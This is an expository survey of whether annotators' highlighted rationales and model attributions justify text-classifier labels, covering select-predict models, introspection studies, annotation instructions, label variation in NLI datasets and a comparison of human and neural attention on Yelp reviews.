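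Turri argues that a belief can rest on the good reasons a person has and still not be justified, contrary to what many philosophers had concluded. He gives the example of a juror called Miss Improper, who bases her verdict on the defendant's motive, his threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but thinks this evidence points to guilt because of a tea-leaf reading. Her belief rests on good evidence, but she has used it so badly that the belief isn't justified.

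A classifier can similarly learn that "moving" tends to occur in positive reviews and treat the word as a good sign wherever it appears. Its attributions for our review would then match the annotator's highlight, as with "asthma" in the doctors' notes, but it would also count "the man in front of me kept moving" in the film's favour. Researchers would have to change the words around "moving" to find this out, for example to "neither moving nor funny".

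It is also hard to say when a belief rests on a reason. On causal theories, the reason has to cause the belief, but some causes are clearly the wrong sort. In an example by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but the first belief is not evidence for the second. Other theories require the person to believe that the reason is a good one, which a simple classifier can't do. So even a perfect account of what caused a label would not settle whether the classifier had used anything *as a reason*.

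### Evidence without the step to the label

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, finds three quite different things in NLP datasets under the name "explanation".

- A *proximal mechanism* sketches how to get from the text to the label. One task is to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 against two sentences about it. The explanation is that "it" in the second sentence refers to the album and "on July 1, 1997" gives the date of its release.
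- *Evidence* is the relevant part of the input. For the same claim, it would just be the two sentences.
- A *procedure* is a rule that someone could follow. To decide whether a text describes two people as married, check whether the words "and his wife" stand between their names.

For our review, a proximal mechanism might be that the reviewer mentions an early weakness and then praises how the film turned out, with the later verdict counting for more. A procedure might be to label a review positive when praise follows the word "but". The annotator's highlight provides evidence for the label, but neither a mechanism nor a procedure.

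Tan argues that evidence alone doesn't explain a label, because it gives no information about how it leads to that label. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's terms, an argument has a claim, data offered in support, and a *warrant* that justifies the step from the data to the claim. A highlight provides data without a warrant. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) applies Toulmin's terms to the records that organizations keep of their decisions.

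Leaving the warrant unstated does little harm with film reviews, since everyone knows that praising a film is a sign of liking it. It matters more when readers may not share the warrant. Suppose an annotator labels a comment as a personal attack and marks "people like you". A reader who thinks the comment was merely blunt learns which words she objected to, but not why they amount to an attack. If she decides that a comment is *not* an attack, she has nothing to mark, as Tan points out, because her reason is that something is missing.

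What a highlighted word can justify also depends on the instructions given to annotators. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film. Their annotators were making a persuasive case, so an unmarked word was simply not among the best reasons. In a 2020 study, Cansu Sen and colleagues asked for all the words that reflected the sentiment, which is closer to an inventory, so leaving a word unmarked meant it was not a reason.

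Written reasons can include the warrant, but they often lack it too. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) sampled 100 explanations from each of three datasets, translated them into formal logic, and checked whether the correct answer followed. On average, it did for only 42%. Another 26% needed one more plausible premise, and the remaining 32% contained a logical error or no recognizable argument. One of these, meant to show that plants require animals for reproduction, stated that plants require seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse seeds, which doesn't show that plants need animals to disperse their seeds.

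Logical validity is a strict test. People often leave out obvious premises, and the two annotators agreed on the category for only 72% of the explanations they both checked, so the 26% are not a major concern. The 32% are a bigger problem for anyone who uses written reasons as an answer key, because these reasons fail as justifications whether or not they match a model.

### What readers add to a highlight

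Readers tend to supply the missing step themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution divides the explanation of behaviour into two parts. *Causal attribution* identifies the chain of events that led to the behaviour, and *social attribution* credits someone with an intention behind it, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People readily make social attributions. In a 1944 experiment, participants who watched an animation of moving shapes described the shapes as having emotions and intentions. Similarly, users who see a translation program repeatedly render "doctor" as a man may conclude that it believes all doctors are men.

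A reader may take a highlight as a sign of one of two kinds of behaviour. In *summarizing*, the model picks out everything it needs and then decides on that basis. In *evidencing*, it decides first and then picks out something that supports the decision. Zaidan and colleagues' annotator was evidencing when he marked passages in reviews whose labels he already had. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation must accurately describe the causal chain behind a decision and must also be *human-aligned*, meaning that the model behaves as readers take the explanation to imply.

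In models that first select words and then predict from them, like Lei and colleagues' beer-review system, the selecting network learns from the same task as the predictor, and nothing stops it from working out the label itself. It may therefore not act as a summarizer, even though the predictor sees only the selected words. The paper describes several ways this can go wrong.

A *Trojan explanation* is a highlight that carries information in a form readers won't notice. For example, the selector might mark words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. The predictor could then get the label from the position of the marks and ignore what the words mean. It could also use the number of commas, or treat one label as the default whenever the highlight contains no sign of the others.

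To test whether the pattern of marked and unmarked positions revealed the model's decision, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess the decision from that pattern, without seeing any words. For Lei and colleagues' system on film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On reports of medical trials, it did no better than chance. Guesses based on simple counts from the highlights, such as punctuation marks, capital letters and length, were right 58% of the time on the film reviews, compared with 51% for the same counts from the full text.

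These results show that the predictor could have got some information about the label without using the words themselves, so its reliance on their meaning needs a separate test. They don't show that the predictor used the hidden signals, as the paper acknowledges. Some of the signal may also arise when the selector chooses words for their meaning. If people who like a film tend to give their verdict early, such a selector will mark early words in positive reviews.

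Another failure is the *dominant selector*, which makes the decision itself and passes on words that lead the predictor to the same decision, as in the review of the film about Iran.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a long, mixed review of a book holder, which is sturdy but rather expensive and has clamps that fall off. Two models predict *positive*, one highlighting only the word "nice" and the other highlighting a summary of the review. The first model's selector must have weighed the price against the sturdiness before choosing "nice". A customer who objects that sturdiness shouldn't have counted can't tell whether it did. The summary seems easier to dispute, but nothing in the design guarantees that its selector didn't also determine the prediction before choosing what to highlight.

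A further failure is *loss of performance*. Models that select first usually make more mistakes than similar models that read the whole text. On one set of film reviews, errors rose by 160% for Lei and colleagues' system and by 20% for the later FRESH system. People can highlight their reasons without becoming less accurate because they judge the whole text before marking it, and readers may expect the same of a model. These models, however, have to judge from only the text they selected. This loss seems less serious than the other two failures because developers can measure it and tell users about it.

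The paper's remedy is to reverse the order. In *predict-select-verify*, the predictor $m$ reads the full text $x$ and chooses a label. A selector then picks a highlight $h$, subject to the condition

$$m(h \odot x) = m(x),$$

where $h \odot x$ is the text with everything outside the highlight removed. In other words, the predictor has to give the same label when it sees only the highlight. This is evidencing, openly done. The selector can't influence the label because it comes too late, and no accuracy is lost.

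Many highlights will pass this check, so the paper narrows them down to those that explain why the model chose one label *rather than another*. In one example, a model classified a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology, when the correct category was business. The model chose business when it was given the story without the headline, but adding any one of three words from the headline ("Siemens", "Cell" or "Users") brought back the mistake. Knowing this is useful to a developer, whether or not the highlighted words look convincing.

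Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, however, that a highlight that passes this check need not contain all the evidence the model used. Shown only "moving and funny", our classifier might well predict *positive*, so that highlight would pass, even though in the full review the exclamation mark kept "slow to start" from changing the label to *negative*. A reader who sees "verified" next to "moving and funny" could easily miss that the highlight may be incomplete.

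### Are public reasons enough?

A decision can arguably be justified without explaining what caused it. A survey article quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is a good one, which "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made". People already accept such justifications from one another. For example, a court publishes a judge's opinion without a record of what happened in her brain. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that human decisions are often opaque as well, and that calls for explainable AI can set a higher standard than people meet. A justification should be given at the level of practical reason, where people weigh considerations for and against. On this view, "it calls the film moving and funny" is a good answer to why a review was classified as positive, regardless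 of how the network produced that classification.

The argument is stronger when the reasons have consequences. Binns defines accountability as an obligation to give someone a justification, with the possibility of a sanction if that person finds it inadequate. If a judge's stated reasons fail on appeal, her ruling can be overturned, regardless of what actually led her to it. Similarly, an organization that uses a classifier could commit to publishing a reason for each decision, letting people challenge it, and withdrawing the decision if the reason turned out to be false or irrelevant. The reason would then determine whether the decision stands, even though it played no part in producing the decision. This would address much of Lipton's concern about contestability without anyone having to inspect the network's internals. The organization would also have to publish the warrant, because,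 as *Record Sufficiency* points out, nobody can contest a rule that was never recorded.

Some philosophers accept a similar view even about a single person's beliefs. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and sees that it is sound, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to make him believe it. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, since only the cards made the lawyer believe. The case for a classifier is weaker, because the lawyer at least understands the argument. But an organization whose staff check the published reasons may be in roughly the lawyer's position.

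For a single label, the case for public reasons seems right. If the praise in our review outweighs the complaint, the label is correct, and finding out about the exclamation mark doesn't make it wrong. But good reasons are easy to find. If the classifier had output *negative*, a second network could have highlighted "slow to start", which is a genuine reason for that label. A lender could reject applicants from one district, citing their short credit histories, and accept applicants with equally short histories from another, citing their steady jobs. Every letter it sent might be true, and the unfairness would show up only when someone compared the cases or found out what was driving the decisions. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that rational-looking grounds can also be used to discourage people from contesting decisions that are otherwise unjustifiable.

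Public reasons also do little to help decide whether to use the classifier at all. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats justifying a model's use as a separate kind of justification, which concerns everyone the model might judge. Experts have to supply it by validating, auditing and monitoring the model, because nobody is justified in using an unreliable one. Even many good justifications for past labels would not reveal that the classifier would call "What a waste of two hours!" a positive review. Testing it on reviews with the punctuation changed probably would. Such a test would examine what causes the classifier's labels without requiring a full account of the network.

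Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that in some situations algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. The film review example suggests one reason to agree. When the annotator says she chose *positive* because the reviewer calls the film moving and funny, other people can guess how she will label the next review, since they know she understands the words as praise. Her account may be wrong about this decision and still be a fair guide to her judgement. If a second network attaches the same words to the classifier's label, those words don't help people predict what the classifier will do next.

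## How reliable are annotators' reasons for their labels?

An annotator's reasons can be unreliable because she may be wrong about what led her to the label, or because they may depend on the wording of the instructions and on her own habits. Psychologists have studied the first problem since the 1970s, mostly by asking people why they chose a pair of stockings or a photograph. Work on the second comes from NLP, and much of it is recent.

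### Can people report what moved them?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people name whatever seems plausible given their general theory of what causes that sort of behaviour.

In one study, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

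In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the average frequency of target answers like "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had. This doesn't seem to reflect insight either, because for some targets nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

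A third study comes closer to rationale annotation. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. Their dislike of him had affected how they judged these details, but they reported that the details had made them dislike him. Similarly, an annotator who has already decided that a comment is hostile may read a harmless phrase as a sneer and then mark that phrase as her reason.

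Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The stockings were also an odd test, since the four pairs were identical and gave people no good reason to choose any of them, whereas film reviews contain many good reasons for a label. Nisbett and Wilson also say that people report accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and seems a likely cause, and a phrase like "extraordinarily horrendous" in a review meets both conditions.

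So an annotator who marks those words is probably right about what influenced her label. But she could have inferred this from general knowledge of film reviews, as any other reader could, so her marks reveal little about her in particular. This matters little if the marks only have to justify the label. Her report is more likely to be wrong when she was influenced by something she wouldn't accept as a reason, such as the writer's dialect or the five angry reviews she had just read.

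### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The word-pair study could show that a group had overlooked an influence, but not which members had. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect such errors in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

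Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. The figure was no more than 26% even when counting every sign of suspicion, including those from later interviews. People noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Most simply explained their choice, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others could only refer to the original choice, as when a participant praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

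Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants were just too polite to speak up. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and choose one. They then secretly switched the contents before the shoppers sampled their choice again and explained it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

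Taste in faces and jam is private and little was at stake in these choices, so the results may exaggerate how readily an annotator would defend a label she hadn't chosen. But annotators often knowingly defend labels they didn't choose. Zaidan and colleagues' annotator worked from labels that the dataset supplied, so he can't have been reporting how he arrived at them. His highlights may still be excellent reasons for the labels, and the film reviews in ERASER owe much of their value to that, but the highlights aren't evidence about how people judge film reviews.

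### Predicting without being able to explain

Tan draws a related point from Wilson and Keil, that being able to predict something does not imply being able to explain it. Most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Similarly, most people know that they shouldn't slap a stranger but would struggle to derive this from a theory of morality. An annotator who labels a text is making a prediction in this sense, so her accuracy doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

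Tan adds that people produce explanations even for labels they get wrong. For some tasks, they can't reliably predict the label. Whether a post will become popular, for instance, depends on what other people do, and a model may find patterns that annotators don't recognize. There is little reason to treat annotators' highlights as the right answer for such tasks.

The car analogy is weaker for ordinary sentiment. Unlike the parts of an engine, the words of a review are all visible, and nobody needs a deep theory to explain why "horrendous" is bad. The analogy fits better when readers recognize something without knowing how. An annotator may be sure that "What a triumph" is sarcastic without knowing which words made her think so, but she will still mark some because the task requires it.

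### When verbal reports are sound

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, blamed inaccurate reports on the questions researchers had been asking. In their model, people can report information that has their attention, because it is in short-term memory. They go wrong when a researcher asks about something that never had their attention, because they have to infer an answer. The most direct method is therefore to have people think aloud, saying whatever is on their minds while they do the task.

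Other requests add steps between the thought and the report. Drivers asked to call out every hazard they notice must keep checking whether each thing they see counts as a hazard. People asked for their reasons may need information that, for many activities, they never had. People also remember little about any one case after a long series, and if the researcher asks how they generally did the task, they have to piece together an answer.

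Highlighting meets some of the conditions for a sound report and fails others:

| Condition | Does highlighting meet it? |
|---|---|
| The person attended to the information during the task | Mostly, since she read the words |
| She reports it during the task or straight afterwards | Only if she chooses the label herself and marks the words in the same sitting |
| She reports on one case, not on her general method | Yes |
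| She reports whatever came to mind, without selecting | No, because she has to pick out the words that support the label |
| The request is for her thoughts, not her reasons | No |

The third condition matters because specific reports are harder to invent. Someone can claim to have solved a problem using subgoals without remembering anything about it, but if she describes the subgoals and they fit the other evidence, she probably does remember. A highlight is specific, but the text is still on the screen, so an annotator can find "horrendous" by looking again, whether or not she remembers being struck by it.

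Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats these two papers as typical of the polarized positions on introspection, but they hardly disagree about highlights. Both imply that an annotator who never noticed what influenced her will infer a reason, and Ericsson and Simon cite the finding that people were no better than outside observers at identifying what had affected their behaviour. Researchers who want to know how annotators reach their labels would do better to record them thinking aloud as they read. Those who only want to know which parts of the text support the label don't need introspection, but they do need different annotators, following different instructions, to find roughly the same support.

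### What the instructions change

Guidelines seldom ask annotators directly why a text has its label. Tan considers that question too open-ended to be useful, so researchers ask a narrower one. Zaidan and colleagues asked for "the most important" words that would tell someone to see the film, while Cansu Sen and colleagues asked for "ALL" the words that reflect the sentiment. The two criteria can select different words. If a reviewer mentions that her children begged to go again, that might well persuade a parent to see the film, but it doesn't express the reviewer's own opinion.

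Annotators for one fact-checking dataset had to ask themselves whether the selected sentences alone gave them "strong reason" to believe a claim, and people can differ about what counts as strong. Tan left open how much such wording affects the results.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested the reliability of annotators' reasons on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They used 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense, all with clear and correct answers. Three workers marked the important words in each text. The workers saw the correct answer beforehand and had to mark at least one word.

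Many of the workers did poor work. The website records how often clients have approved each worker's tasks, and researchers commonly use this rate to screen workers. Among workers with a rate above 80%, about 17% of the annotations of the questions contained no marks, although the instructions said that such work would be rejected. With a cut-off of 95%, the share fell to about 1.7%. But at every level some workers marked only the first word of each text, or scattered marks over punctuation and words like "the". Even the website's own "Master" qualification didn't keep them out. Chiang and Lee eventually chose workers by hand after a trial.

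They then gave these better workers seven sets of instructions. Four were vague and differed only in a word or two. Workers had to mark *words* or extract *parts* that either *support* the answer or are *critical for predicting* it. Two more sets added examples, one of short highlights and the other of long ones. Under the last set, which was more precise, workers had to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the answer.

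Rewording the vague instructions had no consistent effect on how much workers highlighted, but showing them examples or giving them the precise instruction had a large effect. Workers marked 45% of the words in the film sentences after seeing examples of long highlights, but 21% under the removal instruction. They also agreed most with each other on these sentences under the removal instruction. Examples didn't improve agreement, and highlights made under different instructions mostly agreed poorly with each other. These patterns of agreement largely didn't appear for the common-sense questions. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because those texts are shorter and people share more common sense than taste in films.

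The instructions also changed which explanation method looked best. Chiang and Lee trained a classifier on film sentences and applied five attribution methods to it. For each method, they took as many top-scoring words as the workers had highlighted on average and measured how well these matched the workers' highlights, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Three of the methods use gradients. Gradient takes the plain gradient, Smooth Gradient averages it over copies of the input with random noise, and Integrated Gradient adds it up along a path from a blank input to the real one.

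| Instruction | Words marked | Gradient | Smooth Gradient | Integrated Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark each word that supports the sentiment | 36% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Extract the parts that support it | 32% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Extract the parts, with long examples | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Mark a word if removing it lowers your confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Integrated Gradient came first under two of the seven instructions and third under the other five. The remaining methods, LIME and one that masks each word in turn, always took the last two places, in varying order.

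Differences of one or two hundredths mean little with only 100 sentences, but the range for Integrated Gradient, from 0.34 to 0.47, is harder to dismiss. The classifier and its attribution scores stayed the same, and only the human annotations and the number of words taken from each method changed. A researcher who wanted Integrated Gradient to rank first could choose the removal instruction and give a respectable argument for it.

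The workers were answering different questions, so it would be wrong to call any of these highlights mistaken. The highlights become a problem when someone reuses them without knowing the question. Chiang and Lee checked the documentation for ERASER's seven datasets. For three, it described the annotators but not the detailed instructions, and for the other four, it gave the instructions but little or no information about the annotators.

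### Same label, different reasons

Annotators' reasons vary even when the instructions are fixed and the annotators are careful. Most of the evidence comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true (*entailment*), makes it false (*contradiction*) or leaves it open (*neutral*). The earlier example of the dog on the race track was a contradiction.

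In *LITEX*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted annotators' reasons for 1,002 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, a dataset with three written reasons and highlights for each pair. They used eight types, such as the meanings of words, missing information, logical conflict and general knowledge. For 61.2% of the pairs, the reasons for the same label fell into more than one type. The figure was 78% for entailment pairs and 48% for neutral ones, where people often just point out that the first sentence doesn't mention something. One person did the sorting, but a second agreed closely on a separate sample.

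Annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons. In one case, two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One meant that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other meant that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A researcher who saw only the marks would count this as perfect agreement. People also sometimes mark different words to make the same point.

*LITEX* includes a small experiment, with 201 cases, on how far a reason determines which words annotators highlight. Two annotators saw the sentences, the label and someone else's written reason, and highlighted the words that supported that reason. Overlap was measured as the number of words marked by both divided by the number marked by at least one. It was 0.889 between the two annotators, but only 0.659 and 0.712 between their highlights and the original e-SNLI ones.

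The high figure doesn't show that the two annotators agreed about reasons, because both had received the same ones. The lower figures are more informative. Two careful readers knew the reasons that accompanied the original highlights, yet still marked noticeably different words. Some of the gap may come from training and instructions, which the two new annotators shared but the original crowdworkers did not. Either way, a model that found the original annotator's exact reason could easily lose a third of its score.

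e-SNLI has another weakness, which Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, point out: the people who wrote the reasons weren't the people who had chosen the labels. Newer datasets have the same person do both. For Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, four annotators worked through the same 500 pairs, chose one or more labels for each, and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label they chose.

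*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the eight types to these reasons and to those in LiveNLI, a similar dataset annotated by crowdworkers. When all four annotators in VariErr chose the same label, two of their reasons belonged to the same type 76% of the time. Among four LiveNLI annotators, the figure was 62%. The match was stronger in the other direction, with people who gave the same type of reason very likely to choose the same label.

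Annotators sometimes gave similar reasons for different labels. In one LiveNLI item, an author "began with a set of hunches" about agency management, and annotators had to judge the statement that the hunches weren't realistic. One chose *neutral* because nothing in the text showed whether they were. Another chose *contradiction* because the text didn't state that they were unrealistic. Both relied on the same data, a gap in the text, but disagreed about the warrant connecting it to a label.

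Annotators' reasons also change when the evidence changes. Riedler and colleagues had people judge a statement against a caption and later against the photograph that the caption described, with five people for each of 225 statements. For the 170 statements on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted, the researchers compared the two reasons each person gave. In 157 of 850 comparisons the person kept the label but changed the reason, and in another 234 both stayed much the same. Because a photograph shows things that a caption leaves out, an annotator who changed a reason that fitted only the caption would be more reliable than one who repeated it.

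### Is the variation error or information?

The traditional view in machine learning is that disagreement is noise. Every text has a correct label, and annotators miss it now and then. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a more careful version from psychology and survey research, where people have long had to work with imperfect answers. They write an annotator's label as

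$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to text $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the true label. The other terms are sources of error. The text itself may be hard or ambiguous ($\beta_j$), as in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". The annotator may have a lasting tendency ($\rho_i$), for example because she lacks medical knowledge. Or she may be tired that afternoon ($\sigma_{ijt}$). Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three sources in VariErr.

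The rival view is that much disagreement reflects different but legitimate readings. Chew and colleagues allow for this with a second version of the model, in which the true label can differ between annotators, as it might for hate speech. They also offer a test for deciding which version better fits a given task.

Neither version quite suits rationales, because a review can have one correct label and several correct reasons for it. If one annotator marks "extraordinarily horrendous" and another marks the refusal "to waste any more words on it", neither has made an error, and we needn't suppose that the truth differs between them, since each has found part of the support for the label. The single value $\mu_j$ would have to become a set of acceptable answers, and an annotator would be wrong only if she marked something outside it.

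Weber-Genzel and colleagues found a way to separate errors from legitimate differences. At least a month after finishing their annotations, the same four annotators reviewed all 1,933 label-reason pairs, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, and a majority of the other three upheld 82.8%.

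Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still stood by their reasons. By that rule, 188 of the 500 sentence pairs had at least one wrong label. The pairs had an average of 1.76 different labels before the check, 1.50 after annotators withdrew the reasons they no longer accepted, and 1.28 when only the reasons that fellow annotators accepted counted. So only part of the disagreement was error, and researchers can estimate how much. The share of errors is probably higher than usual, because the sentences came from a set that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

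The check has limits. One sentence said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement to judge was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator chose *contradiction* because the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". The annotator later rejected this reason, rightly, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum, but two of the three colleagues accepted it. Annotators also saw everyone's reasons together in the second round, so a good argument for another label may have changed their minds. And given the experiments with swapped photographs, annotators who endorse their own reason a month later confirm that it is a good one but don't prove that it led them to choose the label.

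Variation between annotators doesn't look random from one text to the next, as it should if it were mostly carelessness. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained classifiers to identify which of VariErr's four annotators had written a given label and reason. From a single example, the best classifier was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers averaged the numerical representations of 50 examples by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%.

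This is good evidence that annotators have stable habits, but they may not be habits of reasoning. A classifier given only surface features of the writing, such as its length and the use of words like "might", already reached 50.2%. Some annotators also chose *neutral* more often than others. Hong and colleagues' comparison of the types of reason annotators gave is more relevant. One of the four LiveNLI annotators relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of their reasons and another in only 16%, on largely the same sentences.

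Such differences may come from the annotators' backgrounds, but VariErr has too few annotators to show whether they do. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) treats each annotator's reasons as the expression of a perspective, and trains a model to predict a person's labels and write reasons in that person's style, given their identity, age, gender, nationality and education. The four annotators in VariErr are three Chinese master's students aged 22 to 25 and a German postdoctoral researcher aged 33. If the German annotator's reasons differ from the others', the cause could be nationality, age, education or personality, and no analysis of these data can separate them. That would take several annotators from each group, which few datasets of rationales have.

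People who disagree are also fairly sure of themselves. In Riedler and colleagues' study, annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The average was 5.4 when all five agreed about a caption and still 4.7 when they split three to two. These annotators weren't guessing, though their confidence doesn't prove they were right.

Both views seem right about different things. Blank annotations, marks on random punctuation and reasons that annotators later reject themselves are errors, and researchers should remove them. Differences that come from the instructions are neither errors nor perspectives, and better documentation would deal with most of them. The remaining reasons are ones that sensible people give and continue to accept. Averaging these into one highlight, or keeping only the first annotator's, discards correct answers. A second round like VariErr's would suit highlights too. Annotators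 could look at each other's marks a month later and say whether the marked words support the label.

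## Do people and neural networks attend to the same words?

In short restaurant reviews, people and neural networks partly attend to the same words, but the match is weaker in longer reviews. *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (Cansu Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2020) made the first quantitative comparison of the two for text classification. There are good reasons to doubt two assumptions that affect what its results mean: that a highlight records what a person attended to, and that a network's attention weights reveal what its prediction depends on.

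### The Yelp study

The study used 5,000 Yelp reviews. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each review as positive, negative or neither, and then highlighted all the words that indicated the sentiment they had chosen. The paper calls each of the resulting 15,000 sets of highlights a *human attention map*, a row of ones and zeros with a one for every highlighted word.

Beforehand, eight people had tried two ways of highlighting reviews. In one, they read the whole review, decided on its sentiment, and then reread it to highlight words. In the other, they could highlight as they read. Half preferred each method. When they read the whole review first, participants agreed with each other slightly more (73% against 69%), came slightly closer to the researchers' prepared answers, and highlighted less text that went against their chosen sentiment. The researchers therefore had all the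 workers read the whole review first.

The workers judged 94% to 96% of the reviews correctly, going by the reviewers' star ratings. Many of their disagreements came from mixed reviews. One reviewer thought the chicken seemed microwaved, but told people who wanted a quick meal to "go for it.. otherwise look elsewhere". A worker who called this review positive marked "go for it", and one who called it negative marked "otherwise look elsewhere". Some workers also marked single words where others marked whole sentences.

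On the machine side were mainly recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary along. The representation of the word at position $i$, written $h_i$, is the state of that summary when the network reaches the word. The attention layer gives each position a weight $\alpha_i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the network classifies the review from the weighted sum

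$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i.$$

One network processed the text only from left to right, while another processed it in both directions, so its representation of each word drew on the text on both sides. The study also included a version of Lei and colleagues' beer-review system, which selects words instead of weighting them.

### Scoring the match

To compare highlights with weights, Cansu Sen and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the same measure that Brandl and colleagues later applied to gaze. The name comes from a graph, but the score is easier to understand as a count. Pair every word that the annotator marked with every word she left unmarked. The score is the share of pairs in which the marked word has the higher weight, with half a point for each tie:

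$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs won} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{pairs tied}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Random weights score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Take an invented five-word review, with two annotators and one network:

| | The | soup | was | truly | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network's weights | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

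Annotator A marked two words and left three unmarked, which gives six pairs of a marked and an unmarked word. The network gives "wonderful" more weight than all three unmarked words, and "truly" more weight than two of them but not "soup". It therefore scores 5/6, or 0.83, against annotator A.

The study averaged such scores over reviews of about 50, 100 and 200 words:

| Compared with one annotator's highlights | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
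|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Two-directional network | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Left-to-right network | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
| Word-picking system | 0.62–0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.52 |
| **Compared with the words all three marked** | | | |
| Two-directional network | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

On the shortest reviews, the two-directional network's choices came close to the annotators', and matched best on the words all three annotators had marked. The network also favoured the same kinds of words. Adjectives made up 24% of the words all three annotators marked and 23% of the network's top choices. In negative reviews, both the annotators and the network chose about one positive word for every five negative ones, while the left-to-right network chose more than twice as many positive words as negative ones.

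The left-to-right network still classified 91% of the 50-word reviews correctly, only two points fewer than the two-directional one. Evidently a network can do this task well with weights that look quite unlike a person's highlights. This may be because the weights apply to the network's running summary of the text rather than to single words, so a heavy weight on an uninformative word late in the review may still carry the effect of an earlier word like "wonderful".

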